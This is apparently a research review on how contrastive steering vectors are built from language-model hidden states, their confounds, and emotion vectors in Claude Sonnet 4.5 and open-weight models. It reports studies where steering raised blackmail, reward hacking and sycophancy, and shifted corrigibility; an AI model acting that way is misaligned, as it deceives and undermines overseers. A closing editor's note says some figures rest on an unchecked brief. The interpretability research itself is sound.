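# Limits of contrastive activation methods for extracting abstract concepts from language models

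## How contrastive vectors are built and what can enter them

Contrastive activation methods are ways to find a direction inside a language model that corresponds to a concept. A researcher runs the model on two sets of texts that ought to differ only in the concept, records the model's internal states on each set, and subtracts one average from the other. Researchers commonly use the resulting vector to measure the concept in a new text, based on how far the text's internal states lie along the vector. They also add the vector to the model's states while it generates text, which should push the output toward the concept. Researchers have built such vectors for refusal, flattery, honesty and individual emotions, and more recently for moral values and entire ethical theories.

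The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets of texts have in common and keeps everything else. If the sets also differ in length, vocabulary or answer format, those differences go into the vector together with the concept, and the subtraction does not distinguish the two. Whether a vector called "Kantian" has anything to do with Kant therefore depends on the texts used to build it. Comparisons between kinds of concept, such as the claim that the method isolates emotions but fails on abstract values, also depend on the texts used.

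### Hidden states and the linear representation hypothesis

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each one as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. These vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds the result of its computation to them. This running sum is called the residual stream, and its value at a given token after a given layer is the hidden state. Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model from Meta, has hidden states of 4,096 numbers, and Llama-3.1-8B, a later model in the same family, has 32 layers. Because each layer works on the sum so far, editing the hidden state at layer 13 affects all later layers.

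The linear representation hypothesis holds that models represent concepts as directions in their activation space, with more of a concept corresponding to a position further along its direction. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as models that place the days of the week on a circle. The weak version is hard to refute because any concept that isn't a direction can be treated as an exception. The survey proposes that any claim of linear representation should name the model, layer, feature and dataset.

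Whether researchers find a direction for a concept can depend on how they define the feature. In a small model trained on records of Othello games, researchers looked for a direction that separates black stones from white ones and got 62–75% accuracy. When they looked instead for "my stone" against "your stone", accuracy rose to 99%. A failed search may therefore mean that the researcher has divided up the concept differently from the model, which is a real possibility for a distinction as theory-laden as "deontological versus utilitarian".

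Two other tools appear often in this literature. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on hidden states to predict a label. For a hidden state h, it computes w·h + b, and the weight vector w is itself a direction. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate small network that rewrites each hidden state as a weighted sum of learned directions, with most of the weights at zero. There are far more of these directions, called SAE features, than numbers in the hidden state, and many respond to something a person can name, such as the Golden Gate Bridge.

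### Recipes for a steering vector

Most of the recipes are variations on one formula. Take N contrastive pairs, and write h⁺ᵢ for the hidden state on the text that shows the concept and h⁻ᵢ for the hidden state on its partner. The difference in means is

v = (1/N) Σᵢ (h⁺ᵢ − h⁻ᵢ)

and steering replaces the hidden state at a chosen layer, at some or all tokens, by

h ← h + αv

where α sets the strength. A negative α pushes away from the concept.

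**Activation addition** uses a single pair of short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". It takes the difference between their hidden states at a middle layer and adds a multiple of it to the hidden states at the start of another prompt. This takes seconds, but with no other pairs to average over, every difference between the two prompts goes into the vector. Even a textbook pair such as "king" and "queen" is ambiguous. Nguyen and Leng (2025) point out in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* that the pair fits a change from male to female, from words starting with k to words starting with q, and from one playing card to the next one down.

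**Contrastive activation addition**, introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023), builds a vector from hundreds of pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question and differ only in the final answer letter, A or B. One letter stands for the behaviour of interest and the other for its opposite. The method takes the difference between the hidden states at the two letters, averages it over all pairs, and adds the resulting vector at every token after the user's prompt. Tests of every layer in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model found the largest effects around layer 13. In the 13-billion version, adding the vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction by developers) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the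 probability to 0.45. On the same kind of test, adding the sycophancy vector lowered the score from 0.63 to 0.60, although it was meant to raise it.

With **persona instructions**, the contrast is in the request rather than the answer. The researcher writes one instruction that calls for a trait and another that suppresses it or leaves it out, runs the model under both on the same questions, and subtracts one set of average activations from the other. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the procedure can start from just a plain-language description of the trait, which makes it easy to apply to almost anything. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, Xu and Sun (2026) apply it to ethical theories by contrasting a neutral request for a decision and its reasons with the same request plus a definition of the theory.

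Instead of averaging the pair differences, one can use principal component analysis (PCA) to find their **first principal direction**, the direction along which they vary most. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, call this direction a reading vector. To extract a concept, they put each text into a template that names the concept and ends with words like "The amount of happiness is", so that the last hidden state should hold the model's estimate.

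One can also train a linear probe to tell the two sets apart and steer along its weights. *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), which presents a method for making answers more truthful, describes two options for the steering vector. It can be the probe's weight vector, which is perpendicular to the plane dividing the two sets, or the vector that joins their means.

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, argue on theoretical grounds that the mean difference is the best steering vector. A good steering vector v should move each negative example close to its positive partner, so it should minimise the expected value of ‖D − v‖², where D is the difference within a pair. This expected value is the spread of D around its mean, which does not depend on v, plus ‖E[D] − v‖², which is zero exactly when v is the mean difference. Their experiments on a 7-billion-parameter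 Llama chat model mostly support this. On refusal questions, steering with the mean difference gave 90% accuracy, compared with 80% for the probe weights and 64% for the principal direction of the differences. On corrigibility, the figures were 90%, 82% and 68%.

PCA does badly here because it finds the direction in which the pair differences vary most, which need not be the direction they have in common. If every pair differed by exactly the same vector, there would be no variation and so no principal direction. This applies to standard PCA, which subtracts the mean first. Xu and Sun skip that step, and their principal direction has a cosine above 0.999 with the mean difference (a cosine of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). Two papers that both report "PCA vectors" may therefore be using quite different vectors.

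The theorem shows that the mean difference best summarizes how the two sets of hidden states differ, but it does not show that they differ in the concept.

### Wording that differs between the two sides

Suppose a concept shifts the hidden state by 1 unit in one direction. The texts on the positive side also share a stylistic habit, such as using many exclamation marks in joyful stories, which shifts it by 3 units in a perpendicular direction. Every pair then differs by (1, 3), so the average difference is also (1, 3). The cosine between this vector and the concept direction (1, 0) is 1/√10, or about 0.32.

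Adding more pairs of the same kind does not remove the wording difference. Averaging over N pairs shrinks random variation roughly as 1/√N, but the wording difference is the same in every pair, so ten thousand pairs only give a more precise estimate of (1, 3) than ten did. The resulting vector is a very poor detector of joy. A joyful text without exclamation marks projects onto it at 0.32, while a joyless text with exclamation marks projects at 9/√10, or 2.85, nine times as far.

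Many unintended differences between the contrasted prompts can enter the vector. *AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) lists length, syntax, word overlap, answer format and task framing. The answer letters used in contrastive activation addition are a small example of such a difference. Panickssery and colleagues found that the hidden states always separate by letter, but separate by behaviour only from about a third of the way through the layers. If the letter A marked the desired behaviour in every question, the vector would include the full difference between A and B.

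A less visible case arises when a researcher contrasts a model's correct answers with its mistakes. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) examines a task in which the model judges whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. If the mistakes fall mostly on one of the two labels, the difference in means is close to the difference between the labels. Steering with this vector then mainly makes the model prefer one label, although the vector looks like a direction for sound reasoning.

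Using deeper layers does not reliably keep surface wording out of the vector. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a linear classifier identifies the input word very easily from the earliest layers and less well from later ones. Yet the study found the most failures due to surface wording in the middle layers, where the classifier does less well.

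### Wording that two targets share

Ethical theories raise another problem, and the two most relevant to it are Kantian deontology and act utilitarianism. Kantian deontology judges an act by the rule it follows rather than its outcome. A Kantian refuses to deceive a friend because deception treats a person merely as a means. Act utilitarianism judges each act by the welfare it produces. A utilitarian also refuses to deceive the friend if the lie would reduce overall welfare, but endorses a lie that saves a life.

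The persona recipe can also be used to build a vector for each theory against a neutral baseline. Both theory instructions ask the model to apply an ethical theory and include a paragraph defining it, while the neutral instruction does neither. If this common part shifts the hidden state by 4 units along one coordinate, and the choice of theory shifts it by 1 unit along a second, in opposite directions, then the Kantian vector is (4, 1) and the utilitarian vector is (4, −1). Their cosine is 15/17, or about 0.88, so the vectors are similar even though the theories have opposite effects on the only coordinate that distinguishes them.

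Xu and Sun write this as an exact decomposition. For any two vectors,

s = (v_K + v_U)/2 and d = (v_K − v_U)/2

where s is the shared component and d the specific component, so that v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d. When the two vectors have equal length and cosine c, the shared component holds a fraction (1 + c)/2 of the squared length and the specific component (1 − c)/2. In the example that is 94% and 6%.

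Each vector on its own has the same defect as the exclamation marks, since its positive examples contain something the baseline lacks. But here the extra content is partly inherent in the request, because asking for Kantian reasoning also means asking for ethical reasoning. The more closely two targets share a category, the more of each vector represents that category. A steered model may then use more ethical reasoning in general, and a researcher who scores only the Kantian content of its answers will count this as a success.

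### What the remedies can and cannot remove

Counterbalancing spreads the unwanted feature evenly over both sides. If half the pairs differ by (1, 3) and the other half by (1, −3), the wording cancels and the average is (1, 0). Even a 60–40 split gives (1, 0.6), which has a cosine of 0.86 with the concept. Counterbalancing is easy for answer letters. It takes more writing for ethical theories, because "duty" is associated with deontology and "welfare" with utilitarianism, but it can be done with sentences like "our duty is to produce the most welfare," which expresses a utilitarian view using the word "duty."

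Where counterbalancing is impractical, researchers can estimate the wording direction separately and project it out of the vector. This works only for confounds they have already identified, and if the confound's direction overlaps with the concept's, the projection also removes part of the concept.

Matching the wording of the contrasted prompts is meant to prevent unintended differences between them. Wang and colleagues steer between closely related words by giving the model lists of clues, as in a guessing game. For "guilt" and "shame", both lists contain "wrongdoing" and "regret", but one adds "offense" and "confess" and the other adds "exposed" and "blush". Automatic filters discard lists that give away the answer or differ in length by more than two tokens, leaving only about a quarter of the original pairs. Even this closely matched contrast consists of words, so it cannot separate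 the idea of guilt from the words that usually appear with "guilt".

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, use SAE features to filter hidden states before taking the difference in means. They keep only the features whose average activation differs most between the positive and negative sets, and rebuild the hidden states from those. On Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate for one behaviour, coordination with other AIs, rose from 38% to 46% at the best of four settings, while for refusal it fell from 34% to 32%. With 50 test prompts per behaviour, the 8-point gain amounts to four prompts. The method targets random noise, and there is no reason to expect it to remove a systematic difference in wording. If one set used more exclamation marks, for example, the features for them would differ strongly between the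 sets and pass the filter. Zhao and colleagues also claim that noise harms high-level concepts more, but all six of their test concepts are high-level, so the experiment does not compare them with simpler ones.

Subtracting the mean over classes removes the component that several targets share. For example, the mean of (4, 1) and (4, −1) is (4, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions, as they should. Contrasting the frameworks directly, with Kantian texts as the positive side and utilitarian texts as the negative, gives the same result up to length. Either way, the resulting vector is short, so sampling noise affects it more. It also contains every difference between the two sets of texts, so the problem of one-sided wording returns if the Kantian texts use "duty" and the utilitarian ones use "welfare".

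The other remedies are tests, and they leave the vector as it is.

Testing a vector on held-out phrasings shows whether it still works when the wording changes. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) describes vectors for the relation "antonym" that were extracted from English prompts and made the model produce the Spanish antonym in a Spanish context, which a vector for English wording would be very unlikely to do.

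*Random vectors* of the same length are used to check that an effect doesn't come merely from disturbing the model. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction has a typical cosine of about 0.016 with any given concept, so it contains almost nothing of either the concept or the shared request. Comparison with a random vector therefore can't show which of the two produced an effect, and a vector such as (4, 1) will beat it because of the 4 alone. To address this, Xu and Sun compare each vector with the one built the same way for the rival theory.

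*Lexical baselines* measure how much of a probe's accuracy the words alone would give. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) trained classifiers to sort descriptions into ten emotions, where guessing gives 10%. A probe on the hidden states of layer 11 reached 63.6%, a classifier that saw only weighted word counts reached 54.6%, and a probe trained on shuffled labels reached 10.6%. Word counts therefore account for more than four fifths of the probe's margin over chance. This share varies by concept. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word patterns alone detected toxic text with a score of 0.90 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.93 and 0.95 from the hidden states of two models. Word patterns did less well on sentiment, where "not bad" means good.

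A probe may not rely on words even when a lexical baseline performs well, since two classifiers can reach the same accuracy in different ways. A more discriminating test uses texts whose wording suggests the wrong label. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used 220 deceptively worded requests, and the task was to identify the capabilities each request calls for. Probes got all three labels right in 60% of cases, compared with 36–39% for text-based baselines.

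### Reading, steering and isolating

The phrase "the model has a direction for this concept" is used for three different claims, and each needs its own evidence. Claiming that a vector *reads* a concept requires showing that projections onto it predict the concept in new texts and new phrasings, and do so better than the words do. Claiming that it *steers* requires showing that adding it shifts the output toward the concept more than a random vector of the same length does, without badly degrading the text. Claiming that it *isolates* the concept also requires showing that it leaves related concepts unchanged, or at least changes them less.

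A probe that reads a concept accurately from a model's hidden state may still fail to steer the model. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) fitted probes for the birth year of famous people in Llama-2-7B. It then swapped the part of the hidden state along the probe's direction between two people, say one born in the 1920s and one in the 1980s, and checked whether the predicted decade changed to match. An ordinary least-squares probe read the year best, with an error of 0.07 against 0.25 for a probe with a penalty on large weights. But swapping along the least-squares probe's direction left a prediction error of 13.7, the same as with no intervention, while the penalised probe reduced it to 7.1. Some of the least-squares probe's advantage in reading is surely overfitting, because the reading errors were measured on the same 8,000 prompts used to fit the probes.

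The mechanism is simple enough to state. Along each principal direction of the hidden states, the probe's weight is

w = cov/(σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the covariance with the target, σ² the variance of the hidden states along that direction, λ the penalty and n the number of examples. With no penalty, a direction in which the states hardly vary has a tiny denominator, and an accidental covariance turns into a large weight. As the penalty grows, the weights become proportional to the covariance itself. For two classes of equal size that covariance is proportional to the difference in means, which goes some way to explain why the crude recipe steers better than the clever classifier. It is no guarantee, though: Emneby and colleagues found that the effect of intervening improved with the penalty up to a point and then got worse.

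Steering also does not ensure that only the intended concept changes. Adding the vector (4, 1) may well increase Kantian content, but it would increase utilitarian content nearly as much. Philosophers of science call such an intervention fat-handed, because it changes both the target variable and another variable that also affects the outcome.

### Emotions and ethical theories as targets

An emotion seems a more concrete target than an ethical theory. It affects the wording of a whole passage, it is tied to familiar situations such as a funeral or a promotion, and a reader can often recognise it from a single sentence. An ethical theory shows only when there is a decision to make, and then mainly in the reasons given. A Kantian and a utilitarian can reach the same verdict in the same tone of voice, so their long answers may differ only in one "because" clause.

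Emotions and values overlap. Guilt is an emotion, but it includes a judgment that one has done wrong, and fairness and loyalty are values that people also feel. Abstractness alone clearly does not determine how well a vector steers. Wang and colleagues tested vectors for 15 nouns, scoring from 0 to 2 how well each one redirected a sentence from a neighbouring word to the target word. In Llama-3.1-8B, "negligence" scored highest (0.94), ahead of "bank" (0.88) and "clinic" (0.86). "Guilt" (0.79) and "moral" (0.63) scored above "airport" (0.61) and "machine" (0.56), although the two lowest scores went to abstract words, "luck" (0.49) and "ambiguity" (0.44). The set of nouns is small, and making a model write "guilt" instead of "shame" is very different from making it apply Kantian moral reasoning.

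Emotions have rich vocabularies of their own, which help a vector perform well whether or not the model represents anything deeper than the words. Researchers often contrast one emotion with another or with the average of many, but they often contrast an ethical theory with a neutral request, so the resulting vector also includes whatever ethical theories have in common. A fair comparison between emotions and ethical theories would need to use the same type of contrast for both and check how much each vector depends on vocabulary.

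## Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and open-weight models

The most extensive study of emotion vectors is *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), which examines Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each of its 171 vectors is named after an emotion, such as "afraid" or "playful", and adding them to the model's hidden states changed the model's stated preferences and behaviour. Psychologists often place emotions on two scales, valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to agitated). A vector named "afraid" could therefore represent fear or little more than unpleasantness, and both would predict many of the same results.

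### From stories to vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues released neither their code nor their stories, so other researchers have had to rebuild the procedure from its description. In the closest reconstruction, *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) kept every disclosed setting and changed only the model, to Gemma-2-27B, a base model trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant.

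The procedure starts with a list of 171 emotion words and 100 topics. For every combination of topic and emotion, Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes 12 short stories about a character who feels the emotion, without naming it. That makes 1,200 stories per emotion and 205,200 in all. The researcher runs the model under study on each story and averages its hidden states from the 50th token onward, since the opening words may not yet have established what the character feels. Averaging again over the 1,200 stories gives a mean μₑ for each emotion e, and subtracting the mean over all emotions gives

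vₑ = μₑ − (1/171) Σₖ μₖ

The last step uses a set of emotionally neutral transcripts. The researcher runs PCA on the hidden states from these transcripts and keeps the leading directions until they account for 50% of the variance. With those directions as the columns of a matrix U, the final vector is

vₑ ← vₑ − UUᵀvₑ

which removes whatever part of vₑ lies along them.

Most of this design is meant to reduce the confounds described in the previous section. Every topic appears equally often under every emotion, so subject matter contributes about equally to each emotion's mean and largely cancels. Subtracting the mean over emotions removes what all the stories have in common, including the story format and the presence of someone who feels something.

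The design does not remove writing habits that accompany one emotion across all topics. If Claude gives most frightened characters a racing heart, the "afraid" vector will include the racing heart, however many topics the stories cover. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that some dataset confounds probably remain. In a passage Hollowell quotes, they add that vectors drawn from stories "may be biased toward stereotypical or explicit expressions of emotion".

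The effect of the neutral-transcript step depends heavily on the model. In Gemma-2-27B, it removed 18% of the variance of the emotion vectors and raised the correlation between their main axis and human valence ratings from 0.68 to 0.72. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger effect in two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, using eight emotions and a dataset of labelled texts instead of generated stories. In these models, a single direction accounted for more than 99% of the variance on neutral texts at the layers used. The study scored how well each vector picked out its own emotion, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Removing the neutral directions raised the average score over all layers from about 0.61 to about 0.89.

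Whether steering seemed to work also depended on the neutral step. Khan and colleagues built a valence vector by subtracting the average of the four negative emotions from the average of the four positive ones. Without the neutral step, adding this vector shifted the model's sentiment judgments less than the strongest of 50 random vectors did, but with the step it had a larger effect than all 50 in every setting. A researcher who skipped the step could have concluded that these models have no usable direction for valence.

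### Checks against surface form

Sofroniew and colleagues checked in several ways whether their vectors capture more than wording. In one check, they multiplied a vector by the matrix the model uses to turn its final hidden state into scores for possible next tokens. This shows which tokens the vector would promote. For the "guilty" vector, the top five tokens were "guilt", "conscience", "guilty", "shame" and "blamed".

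This is good evidence that the vector isn't mostly about story topics or formatting. It also can't be simple copying of the label, provided the ban on naming the emotion held. Hollowell read 300 of the regenerated stories and found that none used its own emotion word and 298 clearly depicted the intended emotion, although no second reader checked those judgments. But a list of promoted words doesn't separate a concept from its vocabulary, and "shame" in the list for "guilty" suggests that the vector also covers neighbouring emotions.

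In Gemma-2-27B, the same check gave noisier results. The "nervous" vector promoted "anxiety" and "nervousness", and "proud" promoted "proud", "proudly" and "beaming". The list for "guilty" began with "guilt" but continued with the Spanish word "carteles" (posters) and fragments of French and Korean. The top token for "loving" was "goofy". Some of this noise is expected with a multilingual vocabulary of 256,000 tokens.

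Another check uses scenarios that would evoke an emotion in a person but don't name it. If a vector activates on the right scenario, the emotion's name can't be the cause, but other words associated with the emotion could be. A description of a funeral, for example, uses distinctive words even without the word "sad". The scenarios also differ in valence, and a vector that measured only unpleasantness would activate on all the sad, frightening and infuriating ones.

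The result of Hollowell's attempt at this check depended heavily on the scoring rule. In Gemma-2-27B, the vector with the highest raw projection matched the intended emotion in none of 12 scenarios, because some vectors had high projections on every scenario. After Hollowell subtracted each vector's average over the scenarios, the intended emotion ranked in the top 15 of 171 in all 12. Hollowell did not count this as a success because the new scoring rule was introduced after the first one failed. Hollowell also measured at the end of the user's message, a weaker position than the start of the assistant's turn, where Sofroniew and colleagues measured.

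The most demanding check changes only a number in the prompt, such as a dose of Tylenol. Differences in vocabulary therefore can't explain a change in the "afraid" vector's activation. The model has to combine the number with the drug to represent the danger.

This leaves open which property of the situation the vector follows. A dangerous dose is frightening, but it is also bad news, urgent and medically serious, and a vector for any of these would rise with the dose. With only one template, researchers can't even tell whether the vector follows danger or just large numbers; they also need a template in which the larger number is the better outcome. To show that fear in particular is rising, they would want a number that makes a situation more frightening without making it sadder or more annoying, and such cases are hard to write.

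Hong (2026), in *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, repeated the scenario and number checks in the open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with all 171 emotions and reported that both replicated, as did the correlation between emotion vectors and the model's preferences.

### How much comes from the words alone

The stories could not name their emotion, so Hollowell measured how much their other words alone could account for. A language model looks up a fixed vector for each token, regardless of context, before its first layer runs. Hollowell averaged these vectors over the same 205,200 stories and built emotion vectors from the averages in the usual way. These emotion vectors are a lexical baseline because they reflect which words the stories use but not how the words combine.

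Much of the structure was already present in the baseline. The table compares the baseline with layer 31 of 46, which Hollowell used for the main analysis.

| Measure in Gemma-2-27B | Fixed word vectors | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of the first component with human valence ratings | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Correlation of the second component with human arousal ratings | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| Cosine between "afraid" and "scared" | 0.96 | 0.99 |
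| Cosine between "joyful" and "happy" | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The vectors for "afraid" and "scared" are nearly the same before the model has done any computation, so a high similarity between synonyms is not evidence that the model has inferred what the characters feel. Arousal, by contrast, is nearly absent from the words but strong at layer 31, so the layers in between must build it from context.

An orderly map of emotions, with joy near happiness and far from fear, is therefore weak evidence that the vectors represent more than vocabulary. The vectors at layer 31 could still do so, since hidden states there could have the same arrangement for reasons beyond vocabulary, and a change in the dose of a drug would hardly change an average of word vectors.

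### Preferences and misaligned behaviour

To test whether the vectors influence the model, Sofroniew and colleagues wrote descriptions of 64 activities and had Claude choose between pairs of them. They converted the choices into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. An activity's score rises when Claude prefers it to another, and rises more if the other is highly rated. They then steered the model with emotion vectors and recomputed the scores.

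Steering with "blissful" raised an activity's score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had won half its comparisons with a rival would win about 77% of them after the gain and about 15% after the loss. The researchers report a correlation of 0.85 across the 35 vectors they tested.

These effects are large, but they are less informative about which concept causes them. Bliss and hostility lie near opposite ends of the valence scale, and a single vector for "pleasant" would presumably also make activities more attractive when added and less attractive when subtracted. Even if every vector acted only through its valence, the correlation over the 35 vectors would be high, as long as they covered a wide range of valence. Comparing emotions of similar valence, such as anger and sadness, would be more informative.

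The study also found effects on misaligned behaviour, which is behaviour that goes against the developers' intentions. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) reports that steering raised the rates of blackmail and of reward hacking, in which a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task. Khan and colleagues also list sycophancy among the affected behaviours. These results make the vectors of practical interest even if some of them mix several concepts. For example, a vector that mixes desperation with general distress may be enough for someone monitoring a model for trouble.

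Khan and colleagues examined how emotion vectors act through valence by asking the Qwen models whether a text was positive or negative and measuring the log-probability of "positive" minus that of "negative". In the 3-billion-parameter model, steering with joy raised this margin by 1.07 on a set of tweets, and steering with sadness lowered it by 0.82. Steering with each of the eight emotions moved the margin in the direction of that emotion's valence. A vector built directly from positive and negative texts had a larger effect than the emotion-based valence vector in every setting, though the difference was small on tweets.

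Khan and colleagues also deleted the seven-dimensional space spanned by the eight emotion vectors from the hidden states, which cut the larger model's accuracy on tweets from 87.5% to 77.8%. Deleting seven random dimensions lowered it by only half a percentage point, but that was a much smaller change, removing 0.35% of the hidden states' squared length compared with about 8% for the emotion deletion. They therefore scaled down the emotion deletion, text by text, until both changes were equally large. The extra loss in accuracy from deleting emotions then shrank to 1.1 points in the larger model and 2.4 in the smaller one. On film reviews it was under 0.7 points in both, and none of those differences remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

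Comparisons with random controls of equal dimension can thus exaggerate an effect considerably. The effect that remains after matching is modest, and Khan and colleagues conclude that their results "do not establish a uniquely emotional mechanism". Their emotion space contains between 41% and 67% of the squared length of the sentiment direction, compared with about 1% or less for a random space of the same dimension. Deleting the emotion space therefore also removes much of the sentiment direction.

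### Valence in open-weight models

Van der Ben and colleagues asked whether the arrangement of emotions found in Claude also appears in other models. They had two smaller open-weight models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, each write nine stories for each of the 171 emotions. Both models then read both sets of stories, which at least partly separates the effect of the model reading the stories from that of the model that wrote them.

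PCA was run on the emotion vectors at every layer, and the first component was correlated with human valence ratings. The correlation peaked at 0.76 in Apertus and 0.83 in Gemma, compared with 0.81 in Claude. This comparison slightly favors the small models, because each of their figures is the best from 30 or more layers and two sets of stories, while Claude's comes from one layer about two-thirds of the way through. Even so, the correlation peaked between 0.72 and 0.83 in all four combinations of model and stories, which makes it very unlikely that the valence axis is an accident of Claude's training. Hollowell's correlation of 0.72 in Gemma-2-27B, at a layer fixed in advance, also supports this conclusion. That comparison used only 45 emotions, and its 95% confidence interval of 0.54 to 0.85 includes Claude's value.

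The correlation peaks at different depths in the two small models. In Apertus it is near zero for the first half of the layers, then climbs past 0.60 by layer 21 of 32. In Gemma-4-E4B it is high in the early layers and then drops sharply. On the stories written by Apertus, Gemma's correlation falls to nearly zero by layer 18 of 42 and recovers only to about 0.2 in the last layers. A researcher who looked only at two-thirds depth, as in the Claude study, could have reported that Gemma has no valence axis.

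Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that Gemma still carries valence information at layer 18. The overall arrangement of the emotion vectors stays similar through the collapse. A standard measure of similarity between layers, on which 1 means the same geometry, never falls below 0.73 for any pair. Valence can stop being the leading component without disappearing, for instance if it is split between two components when some other difference among the stories grows larger.

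Hollowell found that arousal can be split across components in this way. At layer 26 of Gemma-2-27B, the second component alone had a correlation of 0.41 with arousal ratings, but the best combination of the second and third reached 0.71. A low correlation with one component is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't represent a concept. The same caution applies to negative results for moral concepts when the test uses only the leading direction.

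The correlation between arousal and the second component also depends on which model wrote the stories. It stayed at or below 0.21 in both models with stories by Apertus, but reached 0.45 in Apertus and 0.41 in Gemma with stories by Gemma. Since Gemma's stories raised the correlation in both models, the difference seems to come from the texts. Van der Ben and colleagues suggest that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity, but didn't test this.

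Whether PCA finds an arousal axis also depends partly on how many emotions are in the researcher's word list. Hollowell found a correlation of 0.67 with arousal, close to the 0.66 reported for Claude, but did not count arousal as replicated. When Hollowell repeated the PCA on random subsets of 27 emotions, the median correlation dropped to 0.43. This dependence probably explains why Sun and colleagues, in another 2026 study, found no single component for arousal in three other models.

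None of this work on geometry involved steering, which Van der Ben and colleagues name as the next step and Hollowell leaves for later. Evidence that the vectors change behaviour on a scale comparable to the Claude study still comes mainly from Claude.

### From valence to single emotions

Recovering a valence axis shows that the vectors as a group are arranged from unpleasant to pleasant, but not that any one of them isolates its emotion. If each vector were just a valence component plus random noise, PCA would still find valence as the leading direction, the correlation with human ratings would still be high, and "blissful" and "hostile" would still steer in opposite directions. Yet the vector labeled "afraid" would represent "rather unpleasant" and nothing specific to fear.

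In Gemma-2-27B, the first two components account for 27% and 13% of the variance among the emotion vectors, leaving 60% unaccounted for. Some of the remainder must be noise and writing habits, but some of it is structured. When Hollowell sorted the vectors into ten groups, anger and fear formed separate groups, although both are unpleasant and agitated. On average, 95% of the ten nearest neighbours of each emotion in the anger group were also in that group. The other groups were less distinct, and about a third of the assignments changed with the algorithm's random starting point.

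The results of Khan and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much valence contributes to telling emotions apart. Khan and colleagues tested how well each of seven emotion vectors, three positive and four negative, ranked texts with its own emotion above texts with the other six. The average score was 0.88 in the smaller model and 0.90 in the larger. A detector that perfectly registered valence and nothing else would average 0.79, given equal numbers of texts per emotion. For joy, it would rank joyful texts above all texts from the four negative emotions and do no better than chance against the two other positive ones, scoring (4 × 1 + 2 × 0.5)/6, or 0.83. The other positive emotions would also score 0.83, and each negative emotion would score 0.75.

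The vectors do better than perfect knowledge of valence would allow, so they must carry some information specific to the emotion. But valence alone could account for most of the improvement over guessing, so reporting only the 0.88 would make the vectors look much more specific than they are. The true figures may also be somewhat lower, because the layers were chosen partly on these same texts.

The vectors are less specific at their strongest activations. Hollowell ran the Gemma-2-27B vectors over 47,274 documents of ordinary text and examined the passages where each vector responded most strongly. The passages mostly fit the emotion, but related vectors peaked on the same ones. "Frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their top 20. The top-20 lists for sixteen fear vectors had 320 places but contained only 72 different peaks. These were often descriptions of bodily symptoms, so Hollowell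 compares the whole family to "a single racing-heart detector". Eight of ten joy vectors had their highest value on the same token, a digit in a placeholder for a person's name.

For 90 of the 171 emotion vectors, the strongest response in the collection fell on a number, a punctuation mark, a blank or a function word such as "the". Random directions peak on such tokens even more often, so part of the effect comes from looking at extreme values. Models may also store a summary of a passage's sentiment at uninformative tokens, as earlier work on punctuation and names suggests. In either case, the token with the strongest response is a poor guide to what a vector represents, and averages over a passage are safer.

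A fair standard is that a vector for fear should respond to fear more than to anger, grief or disgust, and that adding it should produce frightened behaviour and have little effect on the others. This requires more than separating emotions by valence, but it doesn't require separate vectors for "frightened" and "scared", which most people use interchangeably. On the evidence from open-weight models, the vectors meet the first half of this standard for broad families of emotion. The second half needs a test like the one the previous section described for rival ethical theories. One would split the "afraid" vector into the part along the valence axis and the remainder, steer with each separately, and see whether the remainder still makes the model act afraid.

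According to Hollowell, Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that a vector may miss part of its emotion concept or include something else as well. They also caution that emotions have no special status for the method. Their study therefore doesn't support the idea that contrastive methods succeed with emotions because emotions are a privileged kind of target, although it would be the natural place to look for such support.

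---

Note to the editor: An earlier version of this note wrongly said that I had not drawn on the text of page S3. I have now removed the details that match that page and none of my other sources: two story topics (an eviction notice and a lost ring), a phrase about safe and dangerous doses, and a remark that the method could extract other kinds of concept. The researcher's note says the tool had refused that paper as "not to be used" and said not to look for it at another address, and you have not yet confirmed whether I can use it. The section's account of Sofroniew and colleagues comes from the other pages and your brief. The Tylenol check, the preference figures, and the two cautions about confounds and special status rest on the brief and need checking. If you clear S3, I can fill out the preference and misalignment passages.

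## Emotion and moral-reasoning vectors from the same protocol

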